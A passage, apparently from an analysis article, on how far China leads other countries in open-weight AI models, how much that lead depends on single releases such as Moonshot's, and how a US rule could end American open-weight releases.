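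China's lead looks more fragile, at least on this index. If Thinking Machines had decided in November to keep its weights private, the best score outside China would have been five points lower, whereas the same decision by Moonshot would have lowered the best Chinese score by 14 points, to 32. China's large lead in November came from one Moonshot model, which was also well ahead of the models from Moonshot's Chinese rivals.

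All of these companies publish weights because it helps them sell fine-tuning, cloud computing, chips or support, and any of them could stop. Meta already keeps its best models closed. Losing one company would matter little, but four of the five leading developers outside China are subject to American law, and a single rule could end releases from all four at once.

People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would quickly fall behind newer ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra was the leading American open-weight model in June, but six months later it scores zero on four of the twelve tests in Amazon's table.
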